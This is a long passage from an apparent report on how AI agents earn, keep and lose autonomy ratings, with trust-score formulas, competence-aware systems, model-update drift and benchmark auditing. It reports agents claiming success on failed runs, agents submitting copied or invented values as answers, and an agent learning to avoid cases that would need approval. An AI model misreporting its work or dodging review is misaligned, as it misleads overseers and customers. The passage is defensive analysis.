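after an anomaly, t becomes t(1 − d)

By default, the score t starts at 0.8, the recovery rate r is 0.01 and the decay rate d is 0.3. Each anomaly therefore removes 30% of the score, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score.

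| Event | Trust score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | The agent may use every tool whose trust threshold it meets |
| First anomaly | 0.56 | It loses tools that require more than 0.56 |
| Second anomaly | 0.39 | It loses write access |
| Third anomaly | 0.27 | It loses all access and goes into a sandbox |

After the first anomaly, the agent needs 79 normal outcomes for its rating to return to 0.8. The example policy for a bank requires at least 0.8 to send money, so the agent can't make payments until then. An agent with one anomaly in every 80 outcomes would regain permission to pay just before losing it again.

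Under these formulas, if anomalies occur independently at a steady rate p and the gate doesn't suspend the agent, the score's long-run average is r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + dp).

| Share of outcomes that are anomalies | Average trust score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 3% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.23 |

By the same formula, a score of 0.8 corresponds to an anomaly rate of about 0.8%. Showing that the rate is that low would take 361 clean trials at 95% confidence, but a new agent receives the score before its first action. The score is therefore a reasonable basis for suspending an agent that starts to misbehave, but a poor one for deciding that an agent is qualified. A team could wait to use the score until the agent has earned its level by other means, or start the score much lower.

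Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations by changing one parameter at a time. The agent went into the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial went through. The decay rate had the largest effect, with the agent sandboxed after ten anomalies at a rate of 0.1 and after one at 0.7. Lowering the final threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the number of anomalies needed from two to four. Changing the recovery rate from 0.005 to 0.05 made no difference, as the formulas predict when no normal outcomes occur between anomalies. The test therefore shows how quickly the rule stops an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but it does not cover an agent that makes occasional mistakes among hundreds of correct actions, which is the more common situation for a shop.

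The gate's refusals count as anomalies, as do completed calls that the surrounding software flags as anomalous. This helps against an attacker probing for gaps, but an honest agent can lose trust the same way. For example, the gate refuses a call if the agent skipped a required earlier step, so three such mistakes in a row would put a harmless agent in the sandbox. In tests without attacks, the gate reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of those lost tasks probably involved refusals of legitimate calls, each of which would also lower the agent's score.

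### Provisional skills

The fourth design rates written procedures instead of agents. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a service from their company, Zep AI, that turns records of successful work into skills other agents can load. For example, the shop's agent might learn a procedure for damaged goods: find the order, check the delivery date, ask for a photograph, then issue the refund.

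One successful attempt creates a skill, which starts as "provisional". It becomes "corroborated" when a second, separate attempt supports it. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one attempt, so an agent cannot corroborate a skill by retrying the same refund until it works. The skill becomes "established" only when its trust value reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

The trust value is the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate. For n successes and no failures, it equals n / (n + 3.84). Unlike the mean that Li and colleagues use, it stays low until the skill has many trials.

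| Successes, no failures | Mean with a uniform prior | Lower end of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 73 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 189 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.98, an agent qualifies for promotion after 49 successes if the rule uses the mean, and after 189 if it uses the Wilson bound. The Wilson bound is better for a team that wants to know what its agent can reliably do, and it needs no data beyond the count.

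A separate number, the search weight, decides how high a skill appears when an agent looks for help:

search weight = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate attempts that support the skill, s the number of successful later uses, t the total number of later uses, and k a constant that sets how much the original attempts count. If k is 4, a skill with one supporting attempt starts at 0.5 and one with three starts at 0.75. Six successful uses would raise the first to 0.8, while two failures would instead lower it to 0.33. A new skill therefore ranks below better-supported ones but can still be used on the next task. Chalef and colleagues chose this because some procedures run so rarely that waiting for more evidence would leave agents without help for months.

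A low rank does not restrict what the agent may do with a skill. If the provisional refund procedure is the only match, it will appear at the top of the list. An operator can require a person to approve new skills that use particular tools, and a shop should do that for any skill that spends money.

In tests on three benchmarks, skills that the service compiled from a strong model's work raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The researchers froze the skills during these tests, so the maturity levels and search weights never changed and their effect remains unmeasured. The results also show that a skill's rating cannot stand in for an agent's, because a weaker model can use the same skills and still fail most attempts. On simulated bank customer service, the strong model passed 57.2% of attempts, while GPT-6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting passed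 13.1% without the skills and 21.6% with them.

### Competence and good conduct

The four methods differ most in what they count as a success.

| Design | What counts as a success | What lowers the rating | What the rating mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A high weighted score over 50 actions | A low total, a low safety score or an injected instruction | Both, in one average |
| Li and colleagues | An operation without a violation | One violation | Conduct |
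| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | A normal outcome | A refused request or a flagged call | Conduct |
| Chalef and colleagues | A result that a tool, a person or another system has verified | A verified failure | Competence of a procedure |

If the agent refunds the right customer $60 instead of $40, the method of Li and colleagues records a success, because the agent used a permitted tool for its proper purpose. The trust score of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also records a success unless the shop's software flags the payment. If someone spots the error, the AWS accuracy score falls by two points and the total by half a point. Under the rule of Chalef and colleagues, a failed check of the amount counts directly against the refund skill.

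If the agent instead tries to delete the customer's account while handling a refund, the first two methods penalise it heavily, even if the gate stops the deletion. The AWS safety score falls, possibly below its floor. The refund skill keeps its rating as long as the customer gets the right refund.

An agent can behave well and still be bad at its job, so a shop needs to measure conduct and competence separately. The conduct record should cover all of the agent's work, because an attempt to delete an account during a refund is a reason to distrust everything else it does until someone finds the cause. One serious breach should suspend the agent. The competence record should cover only the tasks its readiness level applies to, and ordinary mistakes should lower that level only when they push the upper bound on the failure rate past what the shop can accept. The AWS design partly makes this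 split with its separate safety floor.

The methods also treat unchecked work differently. The two conduct scores count an unchecked refund as a success, so they can rise for months without any evidence that the refunds are correct. Chalef and colleagues exclude unchecked cases and also ignore an agent's own report that it succeeded. Their rule is safer for judging competence, but a rating can stop changing once the agent works alone, unless staff keep checking a sample.

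Taneja and Weber keep a separate count for each combination of resource and action class. An agent that earns trust by editing documentation in one code repository gains none for editing documentation in another or for reading passwords. Only actions that a person approved count, and one rejection resets the count for that combination to zero. By default, their product grants autonomy after ten approvals, although they argue in their paper that ten is too few.

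## Learning the right level of supervision from human feedback

The rating formulas in current agent systems fix in advance how much a success or a mistake counts. A competence-aware system instead learns from human feedback how much supervision each kind of action needs. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea as a planning method for delivery robots and self-driving cars, before agents built on language models were common. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) set out the full theory and added experiments.

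### The task, the limits and the person

The system combines three models. One of them, the domain model, describes the task. For a robot that delivers parcels on a campus, it lists the situations s the robot can be in, such as waiting at a busy crosswalk, and the actions a it can take. It also gives the cost C(s, a) of each action and the probability T(s, a, s′) that the action leads to situation s′. The robot looks for the lowest-cost way to reach its destination.

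The autonomy model adds levels of autonomy and an autonomy profile κ (kappa), where κ(s, a) is the set of levels the robot may use for action a in situation s. Some limits are permanent, such as a law against autonomous driving in school zones, but the robot can ask a person to lift provisional ones.

The feedback model predicts what the person will do. Its main part is the feedback profile λ (lambda), which gives the probability that the person will approve, refuse, override or give no signal. The robot starts by treating these as equally likely and updates λ as it receives real feedback. The model also includes the burden that helping places on the person, and a function τ (tau) that predicts where the robot will end up if the person takes over.

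| Level | How the action happens | Probability of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| l0, no autonomy | A person does it | τ(s, a, s′) |
| l1, verified | The robot asks first and acts only with approval | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′), plus λ(refusal) if s′ is the current situation |
| l2, supervised | The robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over | λ(no signal) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
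| l3, unsupervised | The robot acts alone | T(s, a, s′) |

"Supervised" has a different meaning here from its meaning in the SANS matrix, where a person approves each action.

The robot chooses an action and a level together, to minimise the combined cost of the task, the level and the person's help. Its competence for an action is the cheapest level it could choose if it knew exactly how the person would respond:

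χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l; λ_H)

Here λ_H is the person's true feedback profile, and q is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and then acting optimally.

One of the driving simulations in the journal paper sets the penalty for human involvement at 10 for driving the car, 2 for approving a manoeuvre, 1 for watching and 0 for leaving the car alone. An override adds 10, because the person then has to finish the manoeuvre. If the car expects the driver to override a left turn with probability q, the expected penalty is 1 + 10q for supervision and 10 for handing over the wheel. Counting only these penalties, the car should hand over only if q is above 0.9. If the driver never objects, driving alone has the lowest penalty.

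If a driver always responds the same way to the same situation, q is either 0 or 1, and the best level is always either unsupervised autonomy or no autonomy. Basich and colleagues confirm in their simulations that the two middle levels, approval and supervision, are never optimal once the car can predict the driver perfectly. With such a driver, these levels are useful only for finding out what the driver will accept.

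### Gated exploration and the convergence theorem

A robot cannot learn how people react to a level it has never used, but it would be dangerous to let it try any level it liked. Basich and colleagues solve this with gated exploration:

1. For a given situation and action, the robot picks a level that it may already use or one next to it. In the experiments it favours levels that it expects to be cheaper.
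2. If κ already includes that level, nothing changes.
3. If not, the robot asks the person for permission to try it.
4. If the person agrees, the robot adds the level to κ. If the person refuses, κ stays as it was.

For example, a car may start with permission to overtake a parked truck only under supervision. After many daytime passes in light traffic with hardly any overrides, it asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. If the robot starts with only levels of autonomy that the person would allow, it can never gain a forbidden one, because the person must consent to every addition. The researchers call this property level-safety.

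They also prove that the robot eventually uses its best level in every situation, which they call level-optimality. The proof needs four conditions:

- The person's reactions follow fixed probabilities, so the same action in the same situation is always equally likely to draw an approval or an override.
- Every combination of situation and action keeps receiving feedback.
- The robot can reach the best level through a series of adjacent levels, all of which the person would allow.
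- The robot explores through the gate, and stops exploring once one more signal would be worth almost nothing to it.

By the law of large numbers, the estimated λ approaches the person's true profile as signals accumulate, so another signal becomes less and less likely to change the robot's choice. The robot then stops exploring and chooses the lowest-cost level in κ, which by that point is its competence.

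The theorem describes what happens as the number of signals grows without limit, not how many are enough. The third condition can also fail for ordinary reasons. For example, the shop's staff might be willing to approve each refund, and later to let the agent pay alone, but have no time to watch it pay. The agent then can't pass through the supervised level, so it never reaches the unsupervised one.

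### What the simulations found

The 2020 experiments used simulated robots, and the delivery results are averages over 10 trials. When the delivery robot had the same task in every episode, requests for approval fell from 45.8% of its actions to none by episode 100, and unsupervised actions rose to 87.5%. This took about 275 feedback signals, or about 375 when the task varied randomly. In the driving experiment, the car used its best level of supervision in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 signals.

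The journal paper tested a car on a road map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, with simulated drivers who gave the correct signal 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise responded at random. With all three, the car reached its best level in every reachable situation, but it needed about twice as many signals with the 80% driver. A fourth driver began at 60% and improved by 10 points with each route. This was only a mild test of a confused supervisor because the driver was perfect by the fifth of 100 routes.

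The car also learned to choose routes that avoided busy areas such as downtown Amherst, where it would have needed help. That is sensible for a car, but the same incentive could lead to bad decisions in other work. A shop's agent might offer customers a replacement when they deserve a refund, because replacements need no approval.

No person gave feedback or answered the gate in the journal paper's experiments. The software permitted the highest level whenever the estimated chance of an override was below 15%, or below 5% for the riskier manoeuvre of passing an obstacle. Because it used its best estimate rather than an upper bound, it could have given permission after fewer than the 19 or 59 override-free attempts, respectively, that 95% confidence requires. The experiments show that the method can learn a consistent set of rules from few signals, but they don't measure how well it works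 with real supervisors.

### When feedback looks random

The method needs the person to react consistently, but a consistent person can look erratic to a robot that doesn't record the features the person is responding to. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that asks to open doors and gets approval half the time. If it also records each door's size, it may find that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones.

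The method looks for situations the robot has met at least 30 times but where it still can't predict the person's signals. It then searches the robot's unused sensor data for the feature that correlates best with those signals, and retrains the feedback profile with that feature. If the new profile predicts held-out signals better by a set margin, the robot keeps the feature.

The researchers tested this on a simulated campus. At first the robot considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility, the size of the door and whether it opened by push or pull, and gave a random signal 5% of the time. They planted decoys, such as a building where the colour of each door matched its size. With random tasks, the improved robot reached its best level in nearly 100% of situations, while the standard one gained only a few percentage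 points. With a single repeated task, the standard robot stayed below 40% even in the situations it had visited. The improved robot did much better, but it never learned which feature mattered at crosswalks, because its route had only one crosswalk, with no others to compare it to.

The shop's agent could have the same problem if staff refuse some refunds after checking the customer's earlier claims in a system the agent can't read, because there would be no feature for it to discover. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that a feature that merely correlates with the real reason may mislead the robot elsewhere.

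People also differ in what prompts them to override an agent. The journal paper includes a small amount of real data on overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car. The strongest correlation between any recorded feature and any type of override was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, and several features that correlated with one driver's overrides hardly correlated with the other's.

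Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, therefore modeled several operators whose condition varies instead of a single, unchanging person. The robot's plan accounts for who is on duty and whether that operator is, for example, busy or on a poor connection. In a simulated drone survey, the original method reached its best level in only 78% of cases, because it averaged over available and busy operators, while the extended method reached it in 100%. The extended method requires current information on each operator's condition at all times, which is easier to collect in a remote control room than in a shop that doesn't record reviewers' fatigue.

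Even with several operators, the robot must be able to keep learning about them. In the Amherst simulation, it receives no signals when it drives unsupervised, so it cannot detect a change in the driver's standards. Gated exploration adds levels to κ but never removes them. Basich and colleagues expect people's reactions to stabilize as long as the robot's abilities stay fixed. An agent built on a regularly updated language model would not meet that condition.

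### Competence as what a person will allow

A more basic problem is that competence is defined using λ_H, which describes how the person reacts, not how often the robot succeeds, so the robot is only as competent as the person believes it to be. Basich and colleagues chose this definition deliberately because it avoids an arbitrary performance threshold and lets a robot respect limits it can't perceive, such as black ice that its sensors miss.

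It also means that the robot learns the person's mistakes. One simulated driver takes the wheel when another vehicle is waiting behind, even though the car is right to wait for oncoming traffic. Another takes over in snow, although snow doesn't affect how the simulated car drives. In both cases the car learns that it needs a human driver in conditions it could handle. This error wastes the driver's time but is otherwise fairly harmless.

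The opposite error is more dangerous. If the shop's reviewers approve refunds without looking at the photographs, λ will predict approval, the agent will ask to pay refunds without review, and the same reviewers will agree. The system would then be level-safe and level-optimal while paying wrong refunds, because both properties are relative to the reviewers' judgement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the related point that approvals given as a formality leave an agent with more autonomy in practice than its stated level.

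Basich and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the person understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform. In the earlier cost rule, that would mean reviewers catch every error. A shop could avoid this assumption by setting κ from the measured failure rate on each kind of task. The agent could then learn from staff when to use less autonomy than κ allows, but staff approval alone would not raise κ.

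### Use with language-model agents

Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the method to situations the robot can only partly observe and to feedback about what the person expects it to do next. The main obstacle to using the method for language-model agents is probably its domain model, which requires a finite list of situations and known probabilities for the result of each action. A shop that receives complaints as free text doesn't have such a list or know those probabilities.

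In most language-model agents, people still set the level of supervision by hand. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators adjust for each task, tool and policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner, which found that commercial agents often force users to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model.

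*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to a learned λ by predicting whether a user will let an agent see a piece of data, based on past decisions by that user and similar users. People's decisions were fairly consistent, as Basich's method requires. But the system predicts what the user would permit, so it can also reproduce the user's mistakes.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained an agent to choose at each step whether to act or ask, and a human overseer to choose whether to trust or check. They proved that if the two sides' rewards meet certain conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the overseer. They then fine-tuned two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The pair learned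 to ask and check at risky points and committed fewer safety violations.

A check takes place only if the agent asks for one and the overseer decides to look. If the agent chooses to act, the overseer cannot stop it. Overman and Bayati chose this design to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily, but it would be a poor design for a readiness gate, which can't depend on the agent's cooperation.

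## How a rating goes out of date

Competence-aware systems depend on the robot's abilities staying fixed, and readiness levels depend on a similar assumption. The shop's trials record how one configuration of the agent handled customers' refund requests over a few weeks. The rating goes out of date when the agent, its tools or its work change so much that those trials no longer show how the agent performs.

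| What changes | Example | Why the shop may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier puts a new model behind the old name | The shop's own files look the same |
| Instructions or settings | A manager asks for shorter replies | The edit seems unrelated to refunds |
| Tools | The payment system renames a field | The system may accept the old request without an error |
| Tasks or data | After Christmas, most claims concern changes of mind, not breakages | The number of refunds hardly changes |
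| Attacks | Fraudsters start sending AI-generated photographs of damage | The agent still handles honest claims well |
| Long disuse | The agent handles no refunds for two months | Nobody sees how the other changes have affected it |

A change can also leave a rating too low. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), four coding agents took the required action an average of 23 percentage points more often with a revised version of their written skills than with the old one. An unnoticed improvement leads only to some unnecessary reviews, so most remedies guard against decline.

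### New model versions

*AgentSPEX* (2026), which presents a language for describing agent workflows, directly measures how a model update affects whole agents. The researchers ran three coding agents on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with its successor, Opus 4.6.

| Agent | Solved with Opus 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.6 | Change in percentage points |
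|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 71.2% | −6.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 75.6% | −1.2 |
| AgentSPEX | 77.2% | 77.0% | −0.2 |

No agent improved with the newer model, and Live-SWE-agent solved 34 fewer tasks. The researchers think agents are more sensitive to updates when their prompts are interwoven with program code. They didn't test that explanation separately, and their own agent lost the least.

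Two of the three drops could easily be chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite an experiment in which unchanged agents' scores on the same benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers used. In their own study, coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. A larger model gave better results on average, but comparing one run of each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time. One agent gained more than twice as much from the larger model as the other two did. A shop therefore learns little from a single test run or from another firm's experience of the same update.

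An agent's average score can also stay level while it swaps old mistakes for new ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied a pipeline, not an agent, in which a model judges whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would predict such cases. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signals did better on harder mathematics and code. The shop has to rerun its own refund cases to find out which ones the update broke.

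Asking an agent how it will behave is no substitute for testing it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules, and tested them in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. Each model explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose an action in a scenario, and then had that choice challenged. Every model said it would comply, but some swaps between models significantly changed what the agent did and others did not. The shared persona and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and hardly affected the other two. The swaps were between model families, so a routine update would probably have a smaller effect.

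The shop may not know about an update. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only five documented a way to pin a fixed version, and only two published a list of which version each general model name currently refers to. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

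### Changes around the model

An agent's performance can change even when its model version is fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) confirmed users' complaints that the company's coding agent had become worse, although the company had not altered the model service that other developers use. The report attributed the decline to three changes in the surrounding product: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep replies short.

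Anthropic added a standing instruction that limited its agent's text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in performance. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them two models did 3% worse with the instruction. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions, and releases riskier changes gradually.

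Changes to tools can be more damaging, especially for agents that remember past work. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built simple calendar, task-list and mail services and changed one detail in each, such as renaming the field for a meeting's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The services still accepted requests in the old form but ignored anything they no longer recognised, so a meeting could end up with no participants.

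Across six models and 12,624 runs, agents tended to copy their earlier request without checking it. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting success.

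An agent that earned its rating partly through experience can therefore do worse after a change than an agent with no record. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them read back what the service had stored helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The shop should count the agent's memory as part of the configuration and check refunds in the payment system instead of relying on the agent's reports.

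### Changes in the work

A rating can go out of date when the agent stays the same but its work changes. In the flight-delay study, agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, those programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting version. This result is about the programs rather than the agents, but a refund agent tuned on autumn claims faces the same risk in January.

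New attacks also make a security rating out of date. An agent may have resisted every trick its testers knew about in March and still fall for one that fraudsters invent in June. Rerunning the March tests would not reveal this weakness, so the shop has to keep adding new attacks to its test set.

### Retesting on every change

AWS builds retesting into its graduated autonomy design. Whenever a developer changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, an automated pipeline installs the new version on a test system and runs it on cases with known answers. Some cases are hostile, such as messages with planted instructions or requests for private data. One unauthorized tool call in a hostile case blocks the release. A version that passes becomes the fallback if a later version fails.

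How strict that rule is depends on the number of hostile cases, which AWS does not specify. With 20 independent cases, an agent with a 5% chance of failing each one passes the test 36% of the time. If the team reruns a failed test without fixing the agent, up to three attempts in all, the chance of passing rises to 74%. A failed version should therefore need a fix before another attempt.

Even a good retest misses some faults. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) screened upgrades for embodied agents, which control a body such as a robot, and stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades while accepting all 18 harmless ones. The screening was most reliable at spotting changed interfaces and widened permissions, which are easy to read from an upgrade's description. It was less reliable when the only fault was worse behavior.

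A gradual release limits the harm from faults that tests miss. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs its full set of tests before moving an agent to another model, and starts new versions on 1% to 5% of traffic. That share still gives a bank with over 100 million customers plenty of evidence. At 5%, a shop with 50 refunds a week would send the new version two or three of them, and would need almost six months to collect 59 trials. The shop would do better to have staff review all of the new version's refunds for two weeks.

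The AWS pipeline starts when the customer changes something, so a supplier's silent update would not trigger it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms treat a hosted model like any other software dependency and block an update until it passes their tests, but they can only do this if they know about the update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect updates by sending the model a single letter every hour and checking for changes in the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. This costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

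One study monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes in 29 of them. The method can't show whether a change matters for refunds, and some changes may only reflect new hardware. It also works only where the supplier reveals the model's output probabilities, as suppliers did for 23% of the services accessible through one large marketplace. A detected change is a good reason to rerun the refund tests the same day.

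### Test cases in live traffic

The AWS design also mixes invented cases into a small share of the agent's live work. The operator knows in advance which tools the agent should call for these cases and in what order, and the software checks the agent's calls against that list. It ignores the wording of replies, which varies from run to run. The ordinary performance figures exclude the results. When the system demotes an agent for a low safety score, it also reinstalls the last stable version and alerts the operators.

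Planted cases can catch a silent update even if nobody knows it happened. Suppose the shop plants ten a week and an update raises the agent's failure rate to 10%. The chance that at least one planted case fails is 65% within a week and 88% within two. If the shop handles 50 real refunds a week, the agent will get about ten wrong in those two weeks, so planted cases limit the damage but don't prevent it.

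A check on the order of tool calls would pass a $60 refund that should have been $40, so the shop should also compare the amounts. Staff write the test cases in advance, so the shop needs a sample of real refunds to detect a change in what customers ask for. Reinstalling the old version won't work if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

### Expiry dates and triggers

The Security Autonomy Matrix that Zeltser describes for SANS gives every grant of autonomy an end date. When the date passes, any level above Supervised drops to Supervised until the accountable person renews it. If the shop's head of customer service forgets, staff have to approve each refund again, which is inconvenient but safe. The rule doesn't depend on detecting changes, so it also covers those that every other check has missed. Renewal is useful only if the person looks at recent evidence before signing.

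Certain events reopen the decision before the end date. One is a significant change to the agent's model or version, because the agent earned its autonomy under the previous one. Another is reaching a set number of mistakes, such as people having to undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter.

A fixed count of mistakes is easy to apply but ignores volume. An agent that deletes 1,000 messages a quarter and gets 0.1% wrong has a 26% chance of making at least two mistakes, the same as an agent that deletes 20 and gets 5% wrong, although the second agent's error rate is 50 times higher. The upper bound on the failure rate is a better trigger because it accounts for volume.

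### How evidence ages

The shop can also give trials less weight as they age. With a half-life of four weeks, for example, a trial counts as 1 in the week it happens, a half four weeks later and a quarter after eight weeks. This example is not a published standard, and the choice of half-life depends on a judgement of how fast the agent's circumstances change.

If the agent completes 50 clean trials every week, the discounted total approaches a fixed limit:

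50 / (1 − 0.5^(1/4)) ≈ 314 current trials

Putting 314 into the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 0.95% on the failure rate. Without discounting, a year's 2,600 trials would give a bound of 0.12%. The discount keeps the shop from claiming that much certainty from trials that are mostly months old.

| Weeks without work | Equivalent current trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
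| 0 | 314 | 0.95% |
| 4 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 39 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 20 | 14.1% |

Under the earlier cost rule, $40 refunds need review whenever the evidence falls below 31 clean trials, so this agent would return to review after about 14 idle weeks. Deletions need 3,993 clean trials to go unreviewed. With a four-week half-life, the agent would need about 635 clean deletions every week to maintain that total. If evidence ages this way, rare and costly actions will in practice always need review.

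The discount should apply only to successes. If failures also lost weight over time, an agent could regain its level by sitting idle until its mistakes no longer counted. A known failure should stay in the record at full weight until someone has fixed its cause and tested the fix.

Aviation has a simpler rule for disuse. In the United States, a private pilot may carry passengers only after making three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days in the same category and class of aircraft. An airline pilot needs three of each in the specific type of aircraft, and must regain that experience under supervision after a lapse. Three successful trials alone would leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. The rule is workable because pilots have already passed much longer training and tests, so it only has to guard against skills fading from lack of practice.

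An unchanged model doesn't lose skill while idle, but its tools, instructions and customers may change unnoticed. A shop that brings back an idle agent should check what has changed and run a few test cases through the real systems before restoring its level.

### Full and partial resets

A full reset discards all the evidence whenever the configuration changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes this for new model versions. The organisation immediately suspends the agent, deletes the baseline used to monitor its behaviour, and reinstates it only after it passes validation again. Agents in the top two risk tiers can't get a waiver.

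The Agentic Trust Framework's requirements after a model change are less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance's article on the framework calls for continuous validation of Principal agents and automatic demotion after a significant incident, but does not mention model changes. According to *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article by the compliance software company RuleMesh, a change to the underlying model resets the trust evaluation entirely.

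If that is right, frequent updates would keep agents near the bottom of the scale. An agent needs six weeks to become a Senior and 14 to become a Principal. The "deepseek-chat" model changed about every eight weeks, so an agent built on it could work as a Senior for only two weeks in every eight, and would never become a Principal. Its owner would have a strong incentive to stay on an old model, even if the new one were better or fixed a security flaw.

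A partial reset keeps some of the old evidence because a new version usually resembles the last one. But if there is plenty of evidence, keeping even a small share can have the same effect as no reset. If the shop keeps a tenth of its 314 trials, the agent starts with 31, just enough for the cost rule to allow $40 refunds without review. The agent would then be issuing those refunds on its first day with a model that nobody at the shop had tested.

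It makes more sense to vary the reset with the stakes than to carry over a fixed share of the old rating. When a supplier changes its model, version or routing, the chapter *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* in a verification standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, requires a new security evaluation before use continues in high-risk workflows. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for what suppliers should disclose also matches the response to the change. A large shift in capability or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require only a logged notice. A logged notice looks too lenient for a readiness rating, given how one line of instructions affected Claude Code.

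When the model version changes, the shop could immediately send all deletions back to review. Small refunds could resume without review once the new version had passed a rerun of several hundred saved cases, including the hostile ones, and a week of reviewed work had produced 31 clean trials. Small refunds are common enough that the shop can quickly collect new evidence after a full reset, so it doesn't need to guess how much of the old evidence still applies.

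The shop can avoid most of the interruption if the supplier keeps both versions available. The old version keeps its rating and continues to pay refunds, while the new one handles the same claims in shadow mode until it is ready for reviewed work. In aviation, a pilot who moves to a different type of aircraft needs a new type rating, while a variant of the same type may require only training in the differences. Regulators decide which aircraft count as variants, but a shop has only the supplier's version number and its own tests to judge how much a new version differs from the old one.

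## How a rating comes to overstate competence

Some ratings are too high when first assigned, before any update can make them stale. One cause is too few trials, which collecting more fixes. Other causes make failures look like successes, so more trials only make the wrong rating look better supported.

### Passes that the agent did not earn

An automated test records a pass when the agent's answer matches the expected one. The match may be the result of luck, of a value the agent copied or made up, or of a fault in the grading software. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and put the recorded results through four checks:

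1. Re-grading: run the benchmark's own grading code again on the saved output.
2. Tracing: find where each correct value came from. A value that appears in nothing the agent read or computed is unearned, as is one copied from the instructions when the task required a calculation.
3. Claims: compare the agent's final report with the re-graded result.
4. Repetition: run the task five times and see whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

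A language model labels some of the evidence, and fixed rules turn the labels into verdicts. All five configurations repeated the same 50 tasks, on which the benchmark had recorded 84 passes. One pass can fail several checks.

| Configuration | Recorded passes | Failed re-grading | Failed tracing | False claim | Unstable | Cleared all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
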